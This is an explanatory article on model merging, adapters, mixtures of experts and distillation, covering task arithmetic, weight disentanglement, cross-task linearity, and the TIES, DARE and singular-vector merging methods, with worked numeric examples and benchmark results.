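# Model merging and adapters: cheap ways for one AI model to absorb another's skills

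## What does it mean for one model to absorb another's skill?

Model merging and adapters are techniques for giving one AI model a skill that another already has. A company might run a general assistant that drafts letters, answers questions and translates well enough, but often writes programs that fail. The company's software therefore forwards every programming request to a coding model run by another firm, which charges for each call. The company could instead change the assistant so that it programs about as well as the coding model, and stop making the calls. Whether that saves money depends on how many calls it replaces and what the change costs.

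The assistant here is the *generalist*, the model meant to do many tasks, and the coding model is the *specialist*, a whole model trained further to be good at one domain. To *absorb* the specialist is to make its skill part of the generalist, so that nobody needs to call the specialist any more. In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, a survey of the field, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) similarly count a method as "model fusion" only if the resulting model can run without the complete source models. That rules out ensembles, which run several models on the same request and combine their answers, and routing, the company's present arrangement, in which software picks one model for each request.

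### How a specialist grows out of a base model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*, and even a fairly small model today has several billion of them. If two models have the same design and are given the same prompt, but one programs well and the other badly, the only difference between them is their weights.

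A model's weights start out random. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts them step by step over a very large body of text so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result is a *base model*, which has broad knowledge but no specialty. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the weights further on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies worked examples for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training algorithm reinforces the attempts that succeed. This suits programming because a computer can test each attempt.

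*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for merging methods, uses specialists trained this way. They come from eight open models of the Llama and Gemma families, with roughly 2 to 9 billion weights each. Each model was trained into five specialists, for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. The coding specialists learned from Magicoder, a collection of programming problems generated from real snippets of code. The larger mathematics specialists went through reinforcement learning after training on worked examples. Other specialists are trained without worked examples. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for mathematics and one for programming, both trained from the same 7-billion-weight base, Olmo 3, by reinforcement learning alone.

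Fine-tuning of this kind changes the values of the weights but not their arrangement. Every weight in the coding specialist therefore has a counterpart at the same place in the base model, so we can subtract one from the other. Two separately pretrained models lack this correspondence, even if their designs are identical. As Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, the units inside a layer can swap places, together with the weights leading into and out of them, without changing what the network computes. Two networks that behave identically may therefore store their weights in different orders, and averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Models fine-tuned from the same base largely keep its order.

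A base model is the model a specialist was fine-tuned from, even if it had been fine-tuned itself. In MergeBench, He and colleagues trained specialists from eight base models, four of which had already gone through instruction tuning, a round of fine-tuning that makes a model follow requests. The generalist can be the base model itself or another descendant of the base, as a company's assistant usually is. If it is another descendant, two different sets of changes to the base have to fit into one set of weights.

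### The four routes

**Weight merging** computes new weights from old ones by arithmetic. In its simplest form, the developer subtracts the base model's weights from the specialist's to get the *task vector*, multiplies it by a number called the *merge coefficient*, and adds the result to the generalist's weights. The merged model is no larger than the generalist and, as Song and Zheng point out, takes no more compute to run than any one of the original models.

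**Adapters** keep the model's existing weights frozen and store the new skill in a small set of added weights. The most common kind is the *LoRA adapter*, a pair of small trained matrices whose product is added to one of the model's weight matrices. A developer can keep the adapter as a separate file and load it only for programming requests, or permanently add the product to the model's weights.

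**A mixture of experts** is a network with many parallel sub-networks, the *experts*, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers can build one from parts of already trained models, which is known as *upcycling*, so that the coding specialist's layers sit beside the generalist's and do not overwrite them. The price is a bigger model. (Many papers also call a whole specialist an "expert", which invites confusion.)

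**Distillation** trains the generalist (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the specialist (the teacher). It can work across different architectures because the two models' weights don't have to correspond, but it requires the teacher's outputs and a training run. In the *on-policy* version, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token.

### What the company can get hold of

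Every route changes the generalist assistant, so the company needs the assistant's weights. If it rents the assistant from a provider too, it can make only the changes that the provider's fine-tuning service allows, if there is one. The choice of route also depends on what the company can get from the specialist's owner.

| What is available | Routes it opens |
|---|---|
| The specialist's weights, from the same base model | Merging; mixture of experts; distillation; an adapter, if the specialist's owner trained the skill as one |
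| The specialist's training data, without the specialist | Further training of the generalist, in all its weights or through an adapter |
| The specialist's probabilities for each token | Distillation against the full probabilities |
| The specialist's text only | Fine-tuning on the specialist's answers, in all weights or through an adapter |

A copy of the weights is the most useful thing to have, because a company that has it can also produce the outputs. It can run the specialist on its own machines as often as it likes and record the probabilities, the text and the activations inside the network. It usually lacks the training data. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents not needing that data as a defining attraction of merging. That is broadly true, but of the methods that He and colleagues compare, only plain averaging of the weights uses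 no data at all. Several others need validation examples to choose the merge coefficient, and a few need a sample of the original training set, which in MergeBench meant 1,000 examples.

If a specialist was trained from a different base, the company can still run it and distil it, but combining the weights by simple addition no longer makes sense. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models as of June 2026, according to Cai and colleagues, but only those that share the generalist's base, architecture and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) are easy candidates for merging.

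If the company had the training data but not the specialist, it would have to train the generalist on that data, which is ordinary training more than absorption. He et al. list the usual obstacles to pooling data: it may be unavailable, private, or held by a separate team. If the specialist was trained with reinforcement learning, the "data" consists of problems and a way to check answers, and there may be no written solutions to imitate.

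Researchers call distillation *white-box* when they can see the teacher's token probabilities or internal activations, and *black-box* when they can see only its text. Suppose the coding specialist, at some point in a program, gives 70% to one function name, 25% to a second that would also work, and 5% to everything else. White-box training pushes the student towards all of these probabilities, so the student also learns that the second name was nearly as good, while black-box training uses only the name the specialist happened to print. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difference in terms of the training objective. With probabilities, the objective measures the distance between the two models' distributions, summed over the positions in the text. With text alone, each target distribution puts all its probability on the token that appeared, and the objective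 becomes that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

The company in the example probably has only black-box access to the teacher. A proprietary model behind a paid interface returns text. According to *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling such models, it does not expose logits (the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed), gradients or internal representations. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats white-box methods as impractical for such teachers. Another difficulty is that the text carries more than the skill. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which concerns models that operate web pages, separates the teacher's decisions from its style and phrasing, and points out that a student trained on the raw text has to learn both. A coding specialist's student would presumably learn its habits of commenting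 and explaining along with its programming.

So the company may only be able to distill the specialist it pays for per call. To merge, it has to find another coding specialist with downloadable weights and the right base model, and that one may be weaker.

### Measuring what the generalist gained and lost

*Retention* is the absorbing model's score on a task divided by the specialist's score on the same task. He et al. call this ratio "normalized performance" and average it over all the absorbed tasks; a value of 1, or 100%, means that the merged model matches the specialists on average. The other measure is the change in the generalist's earlier skills, which is its score on each old task after absorption minus its score before. Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100.

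| Test | Specialist | Generalist before | Generalist after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 50 | 72 |
| General knowledge | not needed | 70 | 64 |
| Translation | not needed | 60 | 62 |

Retention on coding is 72 / 80, or 90%. The generalist's old score of 50 was already 62.5% of the specialist's, and absorption closed 22 of the 30 points between them, or about 73%. A retention figure therefore means little without the starting score. It also depends on how good the specialist was, since 90% of a weak specialist's score is easy to reach. Retention can exceed 100%. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports scores on the same kind of scale, where a value above 100 means that the merged model outscores the specialists on average.

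On the old tasks, the generalist lost 6 points in general knowledge and gained 2 in translation, an average change of −2. The standard name for this average is *backward transfer*. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defines it for a model that learns a series of tasks, as the average difference between the model's score on each earlier task at the end of the series and its score right after learning that task. A positive value means that later learning helped the earlier tasks.

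The average of −2 hides most of the damage to general knowledge, as such averages often do. Cai and colleagues therefore ask for benchmarks that report retention for every capability, along with the worst drop on any task. When a generalist absorbs several specialists in a row, the measured loss also depends on the starting point. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, defines a *forgetting rate* that measures the drop from the best score a model reached on a task after learning it. If general knowledge rose from 70 to 74 with one absorption and fell to 69 with the next, the loss would be 1 point from the start and 5 points from the peak.

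### Interference, negative transfer and forgetting

A disappointing score can have different causes. *Interference* is the harm done when task vectors change the same weights in different ways, for instance when the assistant's fine-tuning raised a weight that the coding specialist's fine-tuning lowered. *Negative transfer* happens when a model learns a task worse because it learned another task earlier or at the same time. For example, an assistant with long training in polite conversation might learn programming less well than the base model would have. *Forgetting* is the loss of earlier skills through later training, as when the assistant loses some of its general knowledge while training on code.

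Interference arises as soon as weights are added together, without any training. Negative transfer hurts performance on the task being learned, while forgetting hurts performance on earlier tasks. A lower score on a general-knowledge test can therefore be interference if it follows a merge or forgetting if it follows distillation, and the two have different remedies.

Papers do not distinguish these terms this sharply. *Sharing to learn and learning to share* (2021), a review of methods for learning several tasks, gives "destructive interference" as another name for negative transfer. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) complained that researchers usually described the phenomenon informally, and proposed a formal definition. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in much the same sense as here, to mean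 that data or knowledge from a source domain makes learning in the target domain worse. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define forgetting by measurement, as large negative backward transfer, but their definition does not specify how large the drop must be.

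## How does adding weight differences transfer a skill?

The simplest kind of weight merging fits into two short formulas. Write θ (theta) for the full list of a model's weights. The task vector τ (tau) is

τ = θ(specialist) − θ(base)

and the merged model is

θ(merged) = θ(generalist) + λτ

where λ (lambda) is the merge coefficient. If the generalist is the base model itself and λ is 1, the sum simply gives back the specialist. To combine several specialists, the developer adds up their task vectors first:

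θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … )

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced these formulas and named the method *task arithmetic*. A model with three weights shows how it works.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Specialist A | 1.4 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Specialist B | 1.0 | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| Task vector A | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
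| Task vector B | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Merged, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | −1.0 |

The merged model has both changes in full. Averaging the two specialists would instead give (1.2, 1.85, −1.0), the same as task arithmetic with λ = 0.5. Averaging *k* specialists is equivalent to setting λ = 1/*k*, so with eight specialists each change shrinks to an eighth of its size.

In real models, fine-tuning usually moves most of the weights a little, so two task vectors overlap almost everywhere and partly cancel where they change a weight in opposite directions. Even when two task vectors change different weights, their effects may not add up. Suppose the three-weight model multiplies its input by weight 1 and then by weight 2. For an input of 1, the base gives 2.0, specialist A gives 2.8 and specialist B gives 1.7. A's change adds 0.8 and B's subtracts 0.3, so if the effects added up, the merged model would give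 2.5, but it gives 1.4 × 1.7 = 2.38. The missing 0.12 is the product of the two weight changes, 0.4 × 0.3.

With λ = 0.5, the effects should add up to 2.25, and the model gives 2.22. Halving each weight change has cut the error to a quarter. A smaller λ therefore makes the addition more accurate but the skills weaker. A language model has billions of weights multiplying one another through dozens of layers, so it isn't obvious that adding task vectors should produce anything usable.

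### What the first experiments found

Ilharco and colleagues worked mostly with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks: recognising car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, two sets of digits and two sets of satellite images. Merging two of the fine-tuned models kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average. They then tried every possible subset of the eight, and the best model that combined all eight task vectors kept 91.2%.

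Later groups measured somewhat lower retention on the same eight tasks. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) reports 76.5%, 80.0% and 88.8% on three versions of CLIP, and *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports 77.2%, 79.9% and 87.9%. The table compares the merged scores from Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues with the specialists' average accuracy reported by Ilharco and colleagues. The last column shows how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the specialists the merge closed.

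| CLIP version | Base | Merged, eight tasks | Specialists | Retention | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4 | 71.4 | 90.2 | 76.5% | about 55% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 75.5 | 92.5 | 80.0% | about 54% |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64.4 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 88.8% | about 70% |

So even the merge of the largest model lost nearly a third of what the specialists had learned, despite its retention of 88.8%.

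In a smaller set of text experiments, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a text model, on four language-understanding tasks. For each task, they tried adding task vectors from 427 models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face, and kept the one that helped most on held-out data. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. Half a point is weak evidence after a search through 427 candidates, but it does show that adding a task vector from someone else's model doesn't necessarily hurt performance.

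"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Adding a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the effect must depend on the task vector's direction.

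The analogy experiments tested whether task vectors can be taken apart and recombined. Imagine a developer who wants a model to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones, but has labelled reviews only from Amazon. The developer can fine-tune on the labelled Amazon reviews, then separately on the bare text of reviews from each site, and compute

τ(Yelp sentiment) = τ(Amazon sentiment) + [τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)]

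The bracket is supposed to capture how language on the two sites differs. The gains varied. When Amazon was the target instead of Yelp, a mid-sized T5 improved from 90.8% to 92.7%, close to the 93.2% it reached with labelled Amazon data. The largest T5 gained only 0.1 points on Yelp, out of a possible 0.5. Ilharco and colleagues also applied the method to images. For instance, they built a task vector for sketches of lions from vectors for sketched dogs, real lions and real dogs. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on average, about the same gain as from training on roughly a hundred labelled images.

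### Why averaged weights can work at all

Part of the explanation is *linear mode connectivity*, which was described before task arithmetic. Two networks have this property if the loss (the error that training reduces) stays roughly constant as their weights are mixed in changing proportions, along a straight line from one network to the other. Frankle and colleagues coined the term in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained a network for a while, copied it, and trained both copies further on the same task with different random choices. The finished copies were linearly connected if they shared enough early training. For large vision networks, according to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), sharing the first epochs (passes over the data) was enough. Two models fine-tuned from the same base share far more training than that, because they share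 all of pretraining.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) put this to practical use in *Model soups*. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best version. Wortsman and colleagues instead fine-tuned CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, a standard photo-classification test, and averaged the versions' weights. The best single version scored 80.38%, and the plain average of all 72 scored 79.97%. To make a "greedy soup", the developer ranks the versions by held-out accuracy and adds them to the average one at a time, keeping each only if the average's held-out accuracy doesn't fall. This scored 81.03%. Both averages beat the best single version by about 3 points or more on test images unlike the training photos.

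"Model soups" also maps the error on the plane through the base model and two fine-tuned versions. The error forms a basin and is lowest somewhere between the versions, which explains why their average can beat both. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate (very large steps) can carry a version out of the basin, and including that version then makes the average worse.

The models in a soup, however, have all learned the same task. A coding specialist and a translation specialist don't have equal loss on coding or on translation, so the definition of linear mode connectivity doesn't apply to them. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this point in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, and add that such models may not be connected on the pretraining task either, since fine-tuning can make them forget it. Low-loss paths therefore explain why several models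 trained on one skill can be averaged, but not why two different skills fit into one set of weights.

### Is the network simply linear near the base?

The simplest explanation would be that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that products of changes, like the missing 0.12 above, hardly matter. A network *f* with input *x* would then follow its first-order approximation,

f(x; θ(base) + τ) ≈ f(x; θ(base)) + τ · ∇f(x; θ(base))

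where ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. Under this formula, adding two task vectors adds their effects on the output exactly.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on CLIP by applying the eight task vectors to the approximation instead of the network itself. The individual specialists became much less accurate, so fine-tuning had left the range in which the approximation holds. The merged models were also less accurate. On the eight tasks, ViT-B/32 scored 57.1% with the approximation, against 71.4% with the real network, and ViT-L/14 scored 75.2% against 85.1%. Task arithmetic evidently also uses the non-linear part of the network.

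The linear hypothesis was partly right. The approximated merge kept a larger share of what its own, weaker specialists could do (81.9%, against 76.5% for the ordinary merge, on ViT-B/32), and the skills interfered less with each other. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then trained the specialists inside the linear approximation from the start, which raised accuracy to 76.5% and retention to 85.4%, but made the models slower to train and run.

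### Weight disentanglement

In place of linearity, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed *weight disentanglement*. A network has this property if its output, after any mix of the task vectors, splits into a sum of separate parts:

f(x; θ(base) + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … ) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂) + …

Each α is the coefficient of one task vector. Part g₁ must be zero on every input that doesn't belong to task 1, g₂ must be zero outside task 2, and so on; g₀ is the base model's behaviour on everything else. The merged model therefore gives the same output on a traffic-sign input as it would if the developer had added only the traffic-sign vector. The parts don't have to be linear.

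Researchers can measure interference between two task vectors by counting how often the merged model's predictions differ from those of a model with only the relevant task vector added. On CLIP, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found few differences when the coefficients scaling both vectors were small, and many once they exceeded 1. This fits their finding that the best coefficient is usually below 1.

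Weight disentanglement is a shallow explanation, though, because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues show that it is equivalent to task arithmetic working as intended, with each vector affecting only its own task. It specifies precisely what has to happen, but *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) objects that it leaves the cause open. That paper proves that another property of the network is sufficient for disentanglement. This property is too abstract to impose directly, but it also makes certain weight vectors orthogonal (at right angles to each other), which training can encourage. Ilharco and colleagues had already noticed that the task vectors of different tasks are nearly orthogonal, except when the tasks are similar, as with the two sets of satellite images. They guessed that this near-orthogonality is why the vectors interfere so little.

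Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that disentanglement arises in pretraining and is absent from randomly initialised networks. How pretraining produces it was still an open question in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025).

The definition also assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. This is reasonable for traffic signs and satellite images, but much less so for a language model, where one request may ask for a program that solves a mathematics problem and explains the answer in French. The condition that each part be zero outside its own task has no clear meaning for such a request. All the evidence above comes from image classifiers.

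### Cross-task linearity

Zhou and colleagues studied a network's *features*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They took two models fine-tuned from the same base on different tasks and mixed their weights in some proportion. The mixed model's features nearly matched, in direction and length, a mix of the two fine-tuned models' features in the same proportion. They call this *cross-task linearity*, and found it in small image networks and in the CLIP and T5 models from the earlier merging papers.

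The merged weights θ(base) + λ(τ₁ + τ₂) lie halfway between those of two single-skill models, θ(base) + 2λτ₁ and θ(base) + 2λτ₂. If cross-task linearity holds, each layer of the merged model therefore outputs roughly the average of what that layer outputs in the two single-skill models. When λ = 0.5, those two models are the original specialists.

Zhou and colleagues investigated why an average of features would serve both tasks. They computed the features of two single-skill models at one layer, averaged them, and fed the average into the remaining layers of the unmodified base model. This stitched model could do both tasks, but when they fed in the features of only one model, it could do only that model's task. So the averaged features preserve both skills in a form that the base model's later layers can use.

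They also found that the linearity was stronger with longer pretraining and with fine-tuning tasks that resembled the pretraining task. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks had little effect. This supports the claim by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues that pretraining is what makes merging possible.

Zhou and colleagues derive an approximate form of weight disentanglement from cross-task linearity. The derivation relies on an unproved conjecture that if models 1 and 2 satisfy cross-task linearity, and models 2 and 3 do, then so do models 1 and 3. Even if the conjecture is true, the derivation yields only half of the definition of weight disentanglement. The output splits into a sum with one part per task vector, but nothing guarantees that each part is zero on the other tasks' inputs. If the coding vector also alters the answers to translation requests,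 for example, the translations may get worse even though the effects add up perfectly. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, make the same criticism of linearised networks.

Cross-task linearity is also in tension with the CLIP result. If it held exactly between the base and a specialist, the output would change in a straight line from one to the other, and the first-order approximation would reproduce the specialist perfectly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the approximation doesn't. Both findings can be true because cross-task linearity is only approximate, and a small mismatch in features can change many predictions. A developer therefore can't use cross-task linearity to predict how accurate a given merge will be.

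### A proof for related, unrelated and opposed tasks

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions under which a merge must succeed, without assuming that the network is linear. The proof uses a heavily simplified setting, in which the network is a transformer (the design behind today's language models) with one layer and one attention head, and every task is a yes-or-no classification. Each input is a set of tokens. Some carry a pattern specific to the task, some carry the opposite pattern, and the rest are irrelevant. The right answer is "yes" if more tokens carry the pattern than its opposite.

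The correlation between two tasks is then a single number. It is positive if their patterns point in similar directions, zero if the patterns are unrelated and negative if they are opposed. Li and colleagues add the first task vector in full and the second with coefficient λ. This is also the company's situation, since its assistant is the base plus the assistant's own task vector, and the coding vector comes on top. If the correlation is zero or positive, the merged model does both tasks well provided that

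λ ≥ 1 − correlation + a small constant

so a closely related skill needs only a little of its own task vector. The error allowed on the first task grows with λ, which limits how far the developer can raise it. If the tasks are opposed, no value of λ makes the merged model good at both.

Li and colleagues checked this with an ordinary image transformer that had to tell odd digits from even ones, where each digit was red or green. In the related pair of tasks, odd digits were mostly red in both data sets. In the opposed pair, they were mostly red in one set and mostly green in the other. In the unrelated pair, colour was informative in only one set. The numbers in brackets are percentage-point changes from the specialist's accuracy.

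| Tasks | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 0.2 | 95.6% (0.0) | 92.5% (−3.2) |
| Unrelated | 1.4 | 91.8% (−3.1) | 88.4% (−5.7) |
| Opposed | 0.6 | 79.5% (−16.7) | 62.5% (−33.7) |

Guessing would give 50%, so the opposed merge had nearly lost the ability to do the second task. All these models told odd from even, and they were opposed only because they had learned to rely on opposite colour cues. Knowing what two specialists do may therefore not be enough to tell whether they can be merged.

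The related pair fits poorly with weight disentanglement. It merged best, even though Li and colleagues found no λ that removed the second skill while sparing the first, so the two could not be controlled separately. A company that wants one model with both skills doesn't need them to be independent, as long as each vector's effect on the other's task is harmless or helpful. Absorbing a skill therefore requires less than disentanglement, which still matters a great deal to anyone who wants to remove one.

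The results also differ on the best coefficient. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues usually found that it was below 1, while the proof requires about 1 or more for unrelated tasks, and the best value in the digit experiment was 1.4. The set-ups differ, since the CLIP merges scaled all eight vectors by one shared coefficient, whereas Li and colleagues kept the first vector at full strength and varied only the second. The theorem is not a reliable guide to the right coefficient for a real language model.

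Li and colleagues also prove that a suitable mix of task vectors can handle a new task whose pattern partly overlaps with the known ones. In another digit experiment, combining two specialists' task vectors with coefficients of 1.2 and −0.6 gave 91.7% on a task that neither specialist had trained for, against 88.1% for the better specialist and 92.2% for direct fine-tuning. They prove, too, that a task vector simplified to a rank-1 matrix works nearly as well as the full one. Rank 1 is enough because each of their tasks has just one pattern, and they expect real tasks to need a higher rank. Their main test on a language model, the 1.3-billion-weight Phi-1.5, concerned unlearning, so it doesn't confirm the theorem about combining skills.

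### What the method needs

Task arithmetic, like any simple addition of weights, requires models with the same architecture and the same base model. All the merges by Ilharco and colleagues met both conditions. If fine-tuning added new parts, such as an extra output layer, the developer can merge only the shared weights.

How the specialist was trained also affects how well the merge works. Ilharco and colleagues found that a high learning rate hurts a merge more than it hurts the specialist. A company that downloads a coding model usually didn't choose its learning rate, and the problem won't show up in the model's own test scores. Long training seems less important. In one merge of two image specialists, task vectors taken after a few hundred training steps worked about as well as the final ones.

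Finally, someone has to choose the coefficient. Ilharco and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that scored best on held-out examples. This takes little compute, since each trial needs only an addition and a test, but it requires examples of every skill the merged model is supposed to have. The company would need tests for translation and letter-writing as well as programming, or it might pick a coefficient that improves one skill at the expense of the others.

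Using a single coefficient for the whole model is also crude. In *Escaping Optimization Stagnation*, Wang and colleagues compared it with methods that learn a separate coefficient for each block of weights. On the eight image tasks, an existing method of this kind, aTLAS, raised retention from 77.2% to 91.4% on ViT-B/32 and from 87.9% to 95.8% on ViT-L/14, without using labels. Their own method, which repeats the procedure several times, added another 1.4 and 0.6 points. These scores may be inflated, because the paper describes choosing when to stop by performance on "the validation/test set". Learning the coefficients also takes gradient descent on data from the tasks, which gives up some of the computation that task arithmetic saves.

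## Why do merged skills damage each other, and what reduces the damage?

When two specialists have changed the same weight, a merge has to replace their two changes with one number. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) measure the resulting interference as the variance of the task vectors at that weight. For *K* specialists that changed the weight by τ₁, τ₂, … and so on, with mean *m*,

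interference = (τ₁² + τ₂² + … ) / K − m²

The fraction is the average squared change before merging, and m² is the part that remains after averaging. Three invented cases, each with two specialists, show how the measure works.

| Changes | Mean | Average square before | Square of the mean | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and +4 | +4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| +4 and 0 | +2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| +4 and −4 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

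If two specialists change a weight by +4 and −4, the changes cancel and the merged weight returns to its base value. No merge coefficient can restore what either specialist learned there, because any multiple of zero is zero. If the changes are +4 and 0, averaging halves the first specialist's change, which may contain exactly the skill the generalist is supposed to absorb, but a larger coefficient can undo the halving. Lee and colleagues therefore compute the share of a merge's total interference that comes from opposite signs. This *cancellation ratio* is 1 for +4 and −4, and 0 for +4 and 0.

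The variance measures only how much the specialists' changes to a weight disagree, which is a proxy for harm to the model. If two specialists both increase a weight by 4, their interference is zero on this measure, even if that change harms the merged model.

### TIES: trim, choose a sign, average what agrees

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, attribute the damage to two causes. One is opposite signs. The other is dilution, which occurs when one specialist depends on a large change to a weight and the rest have nudged it slightly for no particular reason, so that the average shrinks the change that matters. Their method deals with dilution first:

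1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest changes (typically the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. **Choose a sign.** At each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. **Average what agrees.** Average only the non-zero changes with that sign, then multiply by the merge coefficient and add the result to the base.

Here is an invented example with three specialists and four weights, in which trimming keeps each specialist's two largest changes.

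| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | +6.0 | +0.4 | +5.0 | −0.3 |
| Specialist B | −0.2 | +4.0 | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| Specialist C | −0.3 | +2.0 | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| Plain average | +1.8 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| TIES | +6.0 | +3.0 | +4.5 | 0 |

At weight 1, TIES keeps A's change in full, while the plain average keeps less than a third of it. At weight 3, TIES drops specialist B's change entirely because its sign is outvoted.

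Yadav and colleagues tested both assumptions. Across eleven language tasks, specialists that kept only the largest 20% of their changes did about as well as the full versions. Reversing the signs of those large changes ruined performance, while reversing the small ones made little difference. The researchers had made these specialists by training only (IA)³ vectors, small sets of numbers that rescale the base model's activations, rather than all the weights.

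TIES merges of these eleven specialists scored 66.4, against 63.9 for task arithmetic and 71.4 for the specialists themselves. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, instead of from the vote, the merge scored 72.0. The right signs therefore improve the merge a lot, but the vote often fails to find them, and getting them this way requires the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid.

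In four further settings, with all weights fine-tuned, TIES beat task arithmetic by 0.7 to about 3.5 points when the coefficients of both were tuned, but scored 8 to 17 points below the specialists. Yadav and colleagues also removed parts of TIES one at a time. On a mid-sized T5 model, the overall size of the update mattered more than the sign vote: dropping the vote lowered the score from 74.5 to 73.1, while fixing the merge coefficient at 1 lowered it to 72.0.

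### DARE: drop changes at random, rescale the rest

DARE, a method from 2024, deletes each entry of a task vector with probability *p* and divides the surviving entries by 1 − *p*. If *p* = 0.9, a change of +4 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming +40, so it is still +4 on average. DARE assumes that fine-tuning stores a skill so redundantly that a random tenth of the changes, scaled up, can have the same effect as all of them. Deletion also makes collisions rare, because with two specialists and *p* = 0.9, both changes to the same weight survive only 1% of the time.

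However, the amplification has a drawback, because concentrating the same average change in a tenth of the weights makes a task vector about √10, or 3.2, times as long. When Lee and colleagues used DARE with p = 0.9 to merge a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, the combined update was 2.85 times as long as the plain average. The merged model scored an average of 30.0 over six tests, compared with 49.5 for plain averaging and 68.0 for the base model. With p = 0.5, the DARE merge scored 39.2.

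*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared five merging methods on eight models, each fine-tuned for eight language-understanding tasks. DARE reduced scores the most on six of the eight models. On Llama-3.1-8B, models merged with DARE scored on average 66% lower than the specialists, compared with 22% lower for plain averaging.

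### Keeping singular directions apart

TIES and DARE treat every weight separately, while other methods work on a layer's whole weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits the change that fine-tuning made to the matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one *input direction* (a pattern in the numbers entering the layer) and produces output in one direction, with a strength called its singular value.

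*Task singular vectors*, a method from 2025, keeps the strongest pieces of each specialist's change, then rotates them so that different specialists' directions are at right angles. The idea is that specialists damage each other when their strong directions overlap, because one task's inputs then trigger another task's change.

Suppose specialist A's strongest piece responds to the direction (1, 0) and specialist B's to (0.8, 0.6). An input along A's direction then triggers B's piece at 80% strength. Rotating the two directions to the closest pair at right angles gives (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The same input now triggers B's piece at only 45%, but A's own piece drops from 100% to 89%, so A loses some accuracy.

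The related Iso-C and Iso-CTS methods also change the strengths, giving every direction they keep the same singular value. The assumption is that a few dominant directions would otherwise suppress the skills stored in weaker ones.

On image classifiers these methods work much better than TIES. *Learning Not To Interfere* compares them on CLIP, using the smallest version, ViT-B/32.

| Method | 8 tasks | 20 tasks |
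|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 71.1 | 61.3 |
| TIES | 75.0 | 64.2 |
| Task singular vectors | 85.7 | 76.6 |
| Iso-CTS | 86.7 | 77.7 |
| Specialists | 92.8 | 91.3 |

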